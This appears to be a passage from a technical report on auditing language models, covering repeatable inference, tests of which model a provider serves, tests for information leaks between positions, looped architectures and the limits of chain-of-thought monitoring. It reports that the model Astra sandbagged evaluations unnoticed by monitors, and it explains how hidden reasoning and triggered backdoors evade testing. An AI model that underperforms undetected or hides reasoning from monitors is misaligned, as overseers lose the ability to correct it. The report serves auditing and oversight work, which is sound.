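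These averages apply when every request is deterministic, but even one deterministic request can slow down all the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in the normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, runs all requests at full speed, then recomputes the tokens of any request marked as needing a repeatable answer, in groups of a fixed size. If a recomputed token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. It also overwrites the cache with the recomputed keys and values. With one marked request in 11, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

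The slowdown has since shrunk further. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

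Other systems give a narrower guarantee. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes batch invariance from position invariance, where a request's result stays the same only if the batch size stays fixed. Many ordinary kernels have position invariance, so a server can get repeatable results by padding every batch to a fixed shape. Qi and colleagues do something similar for selected requests, and state that their method doesn't guarantee equal results across batch sizes. An auditor should therefore ask which batch sizes a developer's guarantee covers.

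### Who can get repeatable answers in late 2026

Repeatable serving is readily achievable but still seems to be the exception. There is no survey, so this judgment rests on default settings and company documents. According to vLLM's *Batch invariance*, the feature works on recent chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, but operators have to switch it on. SGLang also leaves it off by default. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues described deterministic serving as largely confined to debugging and verification. One major developer has gone further, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, with what it calls minimal overhead.

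Customers of closed models have much less assurance that a result will repeat. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a result, and describes a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its servers' numerical configuration. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same settings, warns that answers can vary even when both seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers vary more. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* pointed out that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and that the newer one doesn't have it.

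Some products also no longer let customers control the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so customers can't turn sampling off. An auditor who needs the seed, the temperature or the logits will often have to negotiate separate permission for each.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much a measurement varies when the auditor repeats it without changing anything relevant. An auditor who controls the server can measure it as follows:

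1. Send the same request alone, 50 times, at temperature 0 or with a fixed seed.
2. Send it 50 more times among other requests, and vary their number, length and content.
3. Repeat with an empty cache and with a cache that already contains part of the text.
4. Compare the logits at each position, up to the first token that differs. To compare later positions, feed every run the same text instead of letting each run continue from its own.
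5. If the conclusion has to hold on other chips or software versions, repeat on those as well.

Step 1 is needed because the same request can get different answers even when it runs alone. Qi and colleagues found this on one type of GPU with the default attention software, and the variation stopped when they switched that software off.

For steps 2 and 3, LMSYS has published a test suite. The first test runs one prompt in batches of different sizes, the second mixes short and long prompts, and the third uses prompts that share an opening of varying length. In SGLang's normal mode, with 50 trials per test, the first test produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on the attention software. The third produced 10 to 18 when the shared opening was 2,048 tokens long. In deterministic mode, every test produced only one distinct output.

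Auditors need to test many batch sizes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that adding other requests to the batch generally changed the result, but some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical numbers. Batch size had no effect when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. An auditor who tried one long prompt at two batch sizes could therefore wrongly conclude that batch size never affects the server's results.

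Auditors still need to run the test when a developer says the feature is on. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first batch-invariant code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model that the developers had claimed was batch-invariant, and vLLM's code has changed since.

The noise floor also differs from token to token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran prompts 50 times in batches of 2 to 16, on four models and four types of chip. The logits varied by similar amounts across tokens, but the probabilities varied mainly when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9, because of how logits are converted to probabilities. If two tokens tie at 0.5, raising one logit by 0.125 raises that token's probability to 0.531. If one token's logit leads by 7, the same increase raises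 its probability only from 0.9991 to 0.9992. The variation grew with batch size but differed little between models or chips.

An auditor should measure the noise floor on the comparison at hand rather than reuse one measured on another prompt. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether clearing a stored note changes the probability of a refusal. The auditor runs the system 50 times with the note in place and records how far each result lies from a reference value fixed beforehand, then clears the note and runs it once more. If the note has no effect, the chance that the new result lies farther from the reference value than all 50 others is 1 in 51, or about 2%. That is reasonable evidence for a single comparison, but an auditor who made 100 such comparisons should expect about two false alarms, and would need to do more baseline runs or repeat the test for each apparent finding.

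Auditors also need to know how much benchmark scores vary when the model stays the same. Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one model with 7 billion parameters shifted by up to nine percentage points across different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and GPU generations. If two versions of a model ran on different machines and their scores differ by less than that, the difference may not come from the models.

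If a server passes all of these checks, the floor is zero and any difference is real. Tests that look for a difference of exactly zero depend on this.

### Rare outputs and the case against a single answer

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that repeatability is the wrong goal because a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a tester who looks at one fixed answer per prompt misses most of it. The tester would miss dangerous answers that appear once in many tries, so the model would look safer than it is. Their paper, *Stochastic CHAOS*, gives a stable distribution of answers and stable meaning priority over bit-for-bit identical output.

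Their argument is right about greedy decoding but weaker against batch invariance. A batch-invariant server can still sample. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request at temperatures above 0, so an auditor can draw thousands of varied answers with different seeds and replay any of them exactly. Leaving the server's noise in place wouldn't reveal the distribution anyway. Rounding and traffic produced the 80 answers about Feynman, so their frequencies are weak evidence of how often the model would give each answer when sampling normally.

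Sampling enough is the harder problem. If an output has probability *p* on each try, the chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.001, this gives 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 samples. The number needed is approximately 3 divided by *p*, so an output with a probability of one in a million requires about three million samples. The samples must be independent. If the service uses the same seed each time without disclosing it, all 2,995 requests may return the same answer.

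Logits greatly reduce the computation needed to find an output's probability when the auditor can write down that output. The auditor runs the model once on the prompt followed by the output, reads the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities. If an output has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, its probability is 0.001. The auditor has to apply the same temperature and filters as the real service. Many services exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, which can reduce a small probability to zero.

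A rounding error that shifts an unlikely token's logit by 0.125 changes the token's probability by about 13%, for example from 0.001 to 0.00113. This would rarely affect a safety conclusion for a short output, but the errors can add up over hundreds of tokens.

The bigger limitation is that the method covers only the exact text. A model can explain how to make a poison in countless wordings, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. If the model reasons privately before it answers, the probability of an answer also depends on that reasoning. Auditors therefore still need samples to estimate how often a type of behaviour occurs, but they can use logits for particular strings, such as a password the model should never reveal.

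### Recomputing outputs to check which model is running

An audit result applies to the model the auditor tested. Customers may receive a different version, such as one whose weights the provider has quantized (stored with fewer bits) to save memory. If runs are repeatable, an auditor can check for this by rerunning logged requests on a trusted copy and comparing the outputs.

If a computation repeats exactly, the checker only has to test whether the two results are equal. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that relies on this. If even one bit could differ between honest runs, the checker could not tell an honest provider from a dishonest one. To get identical bits, the checker has to use the same type of chip, software versions and number format as the provider, and divide the model among chips in the same way. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* found identical results when all of these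 were fixed, but major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's hidden states by 1% to 5%.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check that tolerates such differences. It relies on how common server software samples tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, the software uses the seed to generate a random number, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers exactly, so only the logits can differ.

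For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy gives these numbers at one position:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| cat | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| car | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The trusted copy would pick "dog". If the log also contains "dog", the score for this position is 0. If it contains "cat", the score is 0.1, a gap that rounding could explain. If it contains "car", the score is 3.3, and rounding is a poor explanation. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. Checking the text is faster than generating it because the checker feeds in the finished text all at once.

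When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens matched the checker's. On two models with 8 billion parameters, the method reliably detected 4-bit quantization or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the KV cache to 8 bits.

How well the check works depends on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from different GPUs to avoid accusing providers over their choice of hardware. For a third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this widened the range of honest scores so much that the standard score could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. When both sides used the same hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. One widely used software library differed from the others about as much as the compressed cache did, and the researchers left it out of the honest pool. An auditor also has to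 decide which setups to count as honest, preferably before seeing the provider's scores.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) takes a related approach but measures the distance between each run and an ideal full-precision run. Rounding alone should produce a predictable spread of distances, while another model or heavy quantization should produce larger distances.

If the provider won't share seeds, the checker can measure how improbable the logged text is under the trusted copy. For problems such as quantization, this takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples, and a provider can cheat by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. The provider could instead send compressed activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization from just two tokens this way. But a provider could produce the text another way and compute the matching activations afterwards, so the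 activations don't prove that the model generated the text.

Recomputation also depends on a log that hasn't been falsified. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way to verify AI agreements between rival states. Devices on the network cables would record all traffic and give the verifier only a code computed from each record. The verifier would later pick records at random, and the operator would have to produce originals that match the codes. By the earlier formula, if 1% of records came from the wrong model and the check always recognized them, 299 random records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya warns that cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray could each cause a mismatch, and recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate.

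### Tests that need only the text

Customers usually don't get logs, seeds or logits from the provider. If the model's weights are public, customers can still compare the returned text with output from their own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by ranking each response from the service against many responses, typically 100, from a local copy. If the service and the local copy run the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

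Honest providers choose their own temperatures, filters and hidden system prompts, so their responses can differ from those of a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for this. The local copy scores how surprising each response is compared with a typical response of its own. The test then finds the single temperature at which these scores balance out around zero, which corrects for differences that affect all responses alike. It then counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The threshold for this count comes from local runs under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

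The company tried the test on 26 services it judged honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. It then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. The rank test and another older method detected none in the main comparison once their thresholds also allowed for honest variation. The company adapted both competing methods itself, so the exact gap is somewhat uncertain, but honest variation is a real problem for any test that assumes a single correct configuration.

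API-TAIL also missed some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate depended on who hosted it. With ordinary user settings, the test detected 69% of simulated providers that used one company's copy of the old release, but none that used the copy on the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of the answers came from the developer's copy, the test detected only 7% of providers.

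## Checking whether the network is recurrent and in what order information moves

An auditor who can repeat a run exactly can also use paired runs to check a developer's claims about a network's design, such as whether it is recurrent. Another claim, which developers usually leave unstated, is that a language model draws only on earlier tokens. "Recurrent" can describe either a network that carries a stored result from one token to the next or one that sends a result through the same layers several times before producing a token.

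### Recurrence along the text

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent along the text, and hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers. Each state-space layer keeps a block of numbers and updates it with every token. The block stays the same size, whereas a transformer's KV cache grows with the text. Some inputs can corrupt the block. Auditors need access to it because it is part of the model's internal state.

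This recurrence allows less hidden reasoning than it might seem to. After the inputs a, b and c, the toy network from the first section stores 0.25a + 0.5b + c. A program can compute that sum directly, without working out the two earlier results. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) say in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, that Mamba has a similar shortcut. They therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when the software runs it one token at a time.

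### Loops before a token appears

A looped transformer is recurrent in depth. If it has 20 layers and runs through them four times per token, each token gets 80 layers' worth of computation without making the text longer. The two-histories test can't reveal this, because it looks for information that carries over between inputs. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that a looped transformer normally passes no hidden state between tokens beyond what an ordinary transformer passes.

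An auditor who can run code inside the network can count loops by attaching a hook, a small function that runs whenever a layer runs, and counting its calls during one pass. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this on the hybrid model Zamba2 while ruling out errors in their test, and found that each of the model's 38 layers ran once. The count would miss a loop written inside a single layer, so someone should also read the code.

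Loops matter most to auditors who read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several laboratories, recommends reading these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. One reason to read them is that an ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore advises developers to prefer architectures with this limit, other things being equal, until methods for reading a network's internals give similar insight.

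Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a network can complete without passing through a readable step. They also released a tool that calculates an upper limit for any network. Sheffield and colleagues count a step as readable if it produces ordinary text (or code, images and the like) of the kind the model learned to imitate in its first training. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

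depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses logarithms because a machine can add numbers in pairs, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds. With 32 layers and with d and S both at 4,096, the depth is 32 × (48 + 12 + 17) = 2,464. Making the text 32 times as long raises the depth only to 2,624, but running all the layers four times raises it to 9,856.

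Other designs add more. The comparisons below follow Sheffield and colleagues.

| Design | What it passes on without writing text | Effect on hidden depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba and similar layers | A fixed-size block, from token to token | Moderate increase |
| Looped transformer | The result of one loop, to the next loop | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Looped transformer whose loops share a KV cache | Results of late loops, to early loops of later tokens | Grows with every token |
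| COCONUT, a model that reasons in vectors | Its final vector, in place of a written token | Multiplied by the number of such steps |

In a looped transformer with a shared cache, a limit of four loops per token doesn't limit the length of the hidden chain of computation, because token 5 can start from the finished result of token 4. An auditor therefore needs to know how the loops use the cache as well as how many loops there are.

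The measure doesn't account for ordinary training that garbles written reasoning, so a model with a low depth can still write reasoning that nobody understands.

### Why the auditor needs to fix the number of loops

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token summarizes several consecutive steps. If a calculation has 12 steps and the model does four per token, the reader sees the results of steps 4, 8 and 12, and the other nine results stay inside the network. The paper conjectures that this extends to real language models. If so, an auditor can infer little about the amount of computation from the length of the written reasoning.

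Operators can also change the number of loops after training. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) trained a Sudoku model with an average of about 32 loops and ran it with 4 to 64, while the input and output stayed the same length. If an auditor tests a monitor at 4 loops and the public service runs at 32, the test may not apply to the service. Some designs also vary the number from token to token. The auditor should ask for the typical and maximum numbers in real use, then hold the number fixed during each comparison. An auditor who can set the number of loops can give the model the same problems at 4, 8 and 16 loops and see whether steps disappear from the written reasoning while the answers stay correct.

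A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what happens without this access. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report by the news site The Information that Astra uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it and replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply did not include the number of loops or the design of the cache.

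OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it did so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

People disagree about the cause. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not architecture. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed significantly, and that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models. If Astra has loops, a tester who could reduce their number and repeat OpenAI's tests would have much better evidence than either side has published. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects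 of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share this kind of evidence.

### How much of the hidden reasoning people can read

Researchers can read some of a model's internal reasoning, mostly when the model is right. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tested models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. On logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers with those vectors removed. Where the vectors were necessary, the researchers could at best decode the expected reasoning for 65% to 93% of the correct answers. They also tried to recover reasoning without knowing in advance what it should be, which is closer to an auditor's situation. They found a verified account for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which are often the ones an auditor wants to explain.

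The decoding method also affects what people find. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), researchers gave arithmetic questions to Huginn, a looped model, and decoded the same internal vector in two ways. Converting it directly into words gave "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while decoding it through the model's final layers gave digits related to the sum. An auditor who tried only the first method might have concluded that the loop contained nothing readable.

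Ordinary tools may still help with some looped models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many of these models settle into a repeating cycle in which each loop goes through the same stages as a complete ordinary network.

A perfect score can also be misleading. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a small looped model on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. At every loop, she trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from internal values. They all scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. But probes also scored 1.0 on the model before it was trained on the task, and on the input alone. The probe scores at each loop therefore gave no evidence that the loops had computed anything.

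The depth figure also depends on which steps are judged readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising a whole stretch of text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if nobody can read what passes between revisions, and at 1.1 times if people can. A developer that reports a depth should state which steps it counted as readable.

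### Prefix invariance

Whether information moves only forwards is easier to test. In a model that writes one token at a time, the numbers at each position should depend only on that token and the ones before it. Kim and colleagues call this rule prefix invariance. If two texts x and x′ have the same tokens from position 1 to position t, then for every layer ℓ

hℓ(x)[t] = hℓ(x′)[t]

where hℓ(x)[t] is the output of layer ℓ at position t.

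The KV cache and the previous section's method for finding an output's probability from its logits both depend on this rule. If the network can use the next token while predicting it, that probability is wrong. Such leaks are easy to miss in development because they make prediction easier and so may improve the model's scores.

The test takes two passes through the network:

1. Make a random sequence of tokens, and a copy in which only the last token differs.
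2. Switch off caching and attach a hook to every layer to record its output.
3. Run both sequences.
4. For each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs at any position except the last.
5. The first layer where this exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.000001, contains the leak. If no layer exceeds it, the verdict is clean.

A toy network has three layers. The first keeps a running sum, the second subtracts the average of all four positions, and the third doubles the result. The two inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 8.

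| Layer | First input | Second input | Largest difference in positions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running sum | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 1, 3, 6, 14 | 0 |
| 2. Subtract the average | −4, −2, 1, 5 | −5, −3, 0, 8 | 1 |
| 3. Double | −8, −4, 2, 10 | −10, −6, 0, 16 | 2 |

The running sum passes the test because it uses only earlier positions, even though it is recurrent. The second layer leaks because its average includes the last token. The third layer has a larger difference, but that difference originates in the second layer, so the test flags the first layer with a difference rather than the one with the largest.

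### What the test found

In a study published in August 2026, Kim and colleagues planted eight kinds of fault at three depths in each of eight public models, which included transformers, state-space models and hybrids. The test identified the correct layer for all 192 faults. For a model with 135 million parameters, it took half a second or less on an ordinary processor.

They compared this with the usual check, inspecting the attention mask (the causal mask from the first section). Inspection found none of the 192 faults, and could not have, because the researchers altered the layers' outputs and left the masks correct. Inspection could still catch a wrongly set mask, but a mask governs only attention, and two of the eight models had no attention mask.

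On 96 of the faults, spread over four models, they tried other checks as well.

| Check | Passes | Faults detected | Faults located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every layer | 2 forward | 96 | 96 |
| Compare only the final logits | 2 forward | 96 | 0 |
| Compute gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 96 | 96 |
| Shuffle the later text and compare prediction error | 2 forward | 71 | 0 |
| Inspect the mask | None | 0 | 0 |

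Kim and colleagues concede that comparing the final logits detects everything their own test detects. The comparison can't locate a fault, however, because every layer has contributed to the final logits. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model leaks therefore doesn't need access to its internals, but does need logits for every position in the submitted text. An interface that scores only newly generated tokens doesn't provide these.

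### Leaks that short tests miss

All eight models passed, but the tests used sequences of only 48 tokens. Many state-space layers process text in chunks and pass a summary from each chunk to the next. The code that passes the summaries doesn't run when a sequence is shorter than one chunk.

Before running longer tests, the researchers read six implementations of this code in Hugging Face's widely used transformers library. Four followed the reference version. The other two, for Zamba2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, added up the summaries along the wrong array dimension, which could let later chunks affect earlier ones. The researchers predicted leaks in both and found them.

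Nemotron-H uses chunks of 128 tokens. The difference at earlier positions was exactly zero with sequences of 64, 127 and 128 tokens, but 0.74 with 192 tokens. Zamba2 uses chunks of 256 tokens. Changing one token at position 400 changed its outputs from position 256 onwards. The first chunk was unaffected because it receives no summary from another chunk. Replacing the faulty lines with the reference version brought the difference back to exactly zero in both models.

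The same faulty lines appear in both models' code, so the two leaks count as one error and don't indicate how common leaks are. The researchers found the error in the PyTorch version of the code, which runs when a machine lacks certain optional GPU kernels. A commercial server may use the faster version that relies on those kernels. The researchers couldn't test that version, so nobody knows whether it has the same error. An auditor who tests a copy of the model on other equipment could therefore find a leak that doesn't affect customers, or miss one that does.

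### What the interface has to supply

The auditor needs to submit exact tokens, read each layer's output and switch off caching. With caching on, the two passes could run different code or reuse stored results, so a difference between them would no longer show that the layers caused it. Real services use caches, so the cached route needs a separate test. *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, a correction to the transformers library, addresses a fault in the cached route of the model Qwen3.5. When the software received several tokens at once with a filled cache, some layers ignored the stored state and started again from zero, so the result for the first of those tokens depended on whether others came with it.

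The arithmetic has to repeat exactly. Kim and colleagues used 32-bit numbers and repeatable settings, and the difference in a model without leaks was normally exactly zero. Two models, Jamba and Granite, gave differences of about 0.00001. To check whether these were leaks, the researchers changed the input at one position by increasing amounts. In Zamba2, the effect on earlier positions grew about 300-fold as the change grew from 0.0001 to 1. In Granite the effect stayed flat, and in Jamba it never rose above about 0.000015, so the researchers attributed both differences to rounding.

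*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) tested a new model at all 2,048 possible cut-off points and also found small differences at earlier positions, of up to 0.000005. The model passed because the paper's threshold was 0.00001, but it would have failed under Kim and colleagues' usual threshold of 0.000001. An auditor who gets a result in this range should vary the size of the change before calling it a leak.

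Developers should also declare the chunk length, along with the window length of any attention layer that covers only a limited number of previous tokens. The test sequence has to be longer than each of these. Gemma-3-1B, for example, has a window of 512 tokens, and the researchers tested it with 1,536. They didn't vary the batch size or spread a model over several machines, so they could have missed leaks that appear only under those conditions.

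### Clean verdicts from broken models

Three models from the Falcon-H1 family showed no difference at any layer and would have passed, but when the researchers then planted the usual 24 faults in each, the test detected none of them. As loaded on that machine, the models gave identical outputs whatever the input, although the logits looked plausible. A model that ignores its input will always pass a test that looks for differences. The researchers didn't establish the cause, but the software had warned of missing kernels and incompatible extensions.

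The researchers now accept a clean verdict only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model. This positive-control rule applies to any other audit that passes a model when it finds no difference. Auditors can't always follow it. In a later run, the 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 did respond to its input and showed no leak, but the researchers' method of planting faults didn't work on its layers, so they reported the verdict as provisional.

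The researchers couldn't run five other models. Hymba, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning and StripedHyena-Nous needed GPU kernels that they couldn't install. The files of a large Mamba-2 model lacked a setting that the standard software requires, and the researchers didn't have permission to download the 7-billion-parameter Zamba2. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers, who can run their own models, should publish a certificate with each new architecture. The certificate would give the differences at each layer, the threshold, the number format, the test length relative to the chunk length, and the result of the positive control. An outsider could use it to check that the test was long enough and able to find faults, but would still have to trust that the developer ran the test on the released model.

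## Reading, setting and clearing the network's memory

Kim and colleagues could test for leaks with two passes because a leak shows up on almost any long enough input. Other faults appear only after one particular history of inputs. To find such a fault, an auditor has to put the network into the right stored state. How long this takes depends heavily on whether the auditor can read, clear or restore the stored state.

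### Twenty correct inputs in a row

Suppose a network accepts only the inputs 0 and 1 and has a secret sequence of 20 digits. It stores a count of how many correct digits it has received in a row. A correct digit raises the count by one, and a wrong digit returns it to 0. The network gives the same harmless answer at every count below 20, and misbehaves at 20. The auditor knows all of this except the 20 digits.

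An auditor who sees only outputs, and can reset the network, has to try whole sequences. Each of the 20 digits has two possible values, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. A failed attempt rules out only that sequence, because the output after 19 correct digits is the same as after none. In the worst case, the auditor has to enter 20 × 1,048,576 = 20,971,520 digits.

If the auditor can read the count, each digit can be found separately. The auditor enters 0 and looks at the count. If it rises, the digit is 0, and otherwise the digit must be 1. In the worst case, every first guess is wrong. A wrong guess at digit *i* takes one input and sends the count back to 0. The auditor then re-enters the *i* − 1 digits already found and adds the correct value of digit *i*, which takes *i* more inputs. The total for all 20 digits is

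(1 + 1) + (1 + 2) + … + (1 + 20) = 20 + 210 = 230

An auditor who can also save the state before each guess and restore it after a wrong one never has to re-enter anything. Each digit then takes at most two inputs, so the total is at most 2 × 20 = 40 inputs.

| What the auditor can do | Single inputs in the worst case |
|---|---|
| See outputs and reset | 20,971,520 (1,048,576 sequences of 20) |
| See outputs and restore saved states | 2,097,150 |
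| See outputs and read the state | 230 |
| See outputs, read the state and restore saved states | 40 |

Being able to restore saved states without reading them helps the auditor little. The auditor can try two sequences with the same opening without entering the opening twice, which reduces the work to 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 inputs, but still can't tell which saved state is closer to the fault.

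In this example, an auditor with read access doesn't need to understand the stored number, only to know whether it equals its starting value, so a checksum would do. An auditor with set access needs to know what value to put in. One who knows that the number is a count can set it to 19, try both digits, and see the misbehaviour after at most two inputs. That proves the fault exists but doesn't reveal the first 19 digits.

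The gap widens quickly as sequences get longer. With 40 digits, an auditor who can read the memory needs at most 860 inputs, and one who can also restore it needs at most 80, while the number of sequences rises to about 1.1 trillion.

### What the theory of state machines adds

Edward Moore began the study of this problem in a 1956 paper about experiments on machines whose structure the experimenter can't see. The machines have a finite number of states, and each input moves them from one state to another. The 20-digit network is a "combination lock", a kind of machine that *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) credits to Moore. The 1999 paper proves that a tester who has only outputs and a reset may need at least pⁿ⁻¹ inputs, where *p* is the number of possible inputs and *n* is the number of states. The network has two possible inputs and 21 states (the counts from 0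 to 20), so the bound is 2²⁰.

The proof shows why a cleverer search would not help. If a tester stops earlier and declares the machine safe, at least one sequence never appeared during the test. A machine with that sequence as its combination would have given the same answers, so the tester has not ruled it out.

Peled and colleagues call combination locks "rather pathological". They show that for almost all machines with randomly chosen connections, a much shorter test detects an error if there is one. This is more reassuring about accidental faults than about backdoors, because someone who plants a backdoor can choose the worst case.

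The theory also names the permissions in this section. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis call an input that makes a machine output its state a status message, and they call a reset reliable if it actually returns the machine to its starting state. They consider a tester who has the machine's design and wants to know whether the machine matches it. With a reliable status message, the tester can run one sequence of inputs that uses every transition and check the state at each step. For a machine with three states and two inputs, this takes six inputs and seven status messages. If the status message might be faulty, the tester sends it twice in a row at least once in every state. Auditors can take the same precaution with software that reads a network's memory, since a tool that changes the memory while reading it could invalidate all later results.

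All of this assumes a limit on the number of states. Without one, as Lee and Yannakakis point out, a test of any length may fail to reach the faulty part of the machine. Yannakakis writes in a set of lecture slides, *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, that *k* states missing from the design can multiply the length of the test by *dᵏ*, where *d* is the number of possible inputs. With two inputs, 20 missing states can make the test about a million times as long. An incomplete list of a system's state can therefore greatly lengthen the test for a tester who works only from outputs.

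### Learning the whole machine

Dana Angluin published a method in 1987 for working out a machine's complete structure by asking two kinds of question. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define both for machines that accept or reject sequences. In a membership question, the learner picks a sequence and finds out whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence question, the learner proposes a complete model of the machine, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a sequence on which the model is wrong. If the learner can reset the machine, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states.

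This is consistent with the proof about combination locks, because the teacher finds the sequences that refute wrong models. A learner who faces the 20-digit network would first propose a model that is always harmless. Only a sequence containing the 20 digits can refute this model, and an auditor has no teacher to supply it. Peled and colleagues replace the teacher with systematic tests of each proposed model, which again take exponential time.

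Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire extended Angluin's approach to machines without a reset. They use a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine ends up in. For a lamp with one button, a single press is enough. If the lamp is then lit, it is in the "on" state, whatever state it was in before. Yannakakis lists their method as polynomial too, though it relies on random choices.

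Without a reset, even a tester with a complete diagram of the machine may be unable to establish which state it started in. Similarly, an auditor of an assistant whose memory nobody can clear might learn how the assistant responds from now on, but not what earlier users had left in its memory.

Researchers have also used Angluin's method to extract a small state machine that imitates a recurrent network. The network itself answers the membership questions. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav replaced the teacher's check of the learner's model with one that reads the network's hidden states. They divided the possible hidden states into regions, treated each region as one state, and compared the resulting machine with the learner's model. If the two disagreed, either the model was wrong or the regions were too coarse. The method found short inputs that some networks misclassified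 despite perfect test scores.

### Why real networks are harder to search

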